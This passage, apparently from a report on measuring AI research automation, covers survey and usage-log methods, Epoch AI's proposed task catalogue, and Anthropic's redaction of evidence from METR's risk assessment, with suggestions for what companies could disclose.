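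METR still thinks questionnaires can be useful if researchers choose the questions carefully and also study how people spend their time. Epoch AI proposes a catalogue of AI research tasks modelled on O\*NET. Researchers could use it to ask about uplift on each kind of work in surveys, and companies could use it to classify their usage logs. The survey answers could supply the time shares in Amdahl's law if someone also records how long each kind of work took before AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, as summarised by astrangeattractor, recommends tracking several measures together, including how researchers divide their time and how R&D spending is split between labour and capital, because no single measure reflects automation perfectly.

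Outsiders can't yet check most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify and promises the company's own analysis within weeks. Companies could also publish useful facts that would reveal little about how to build a model, such as its benchmark scores and the date it became available to most of their staff, even if they never release it. Outside researchers could then estimate the pace of progress without waiting for public launches.
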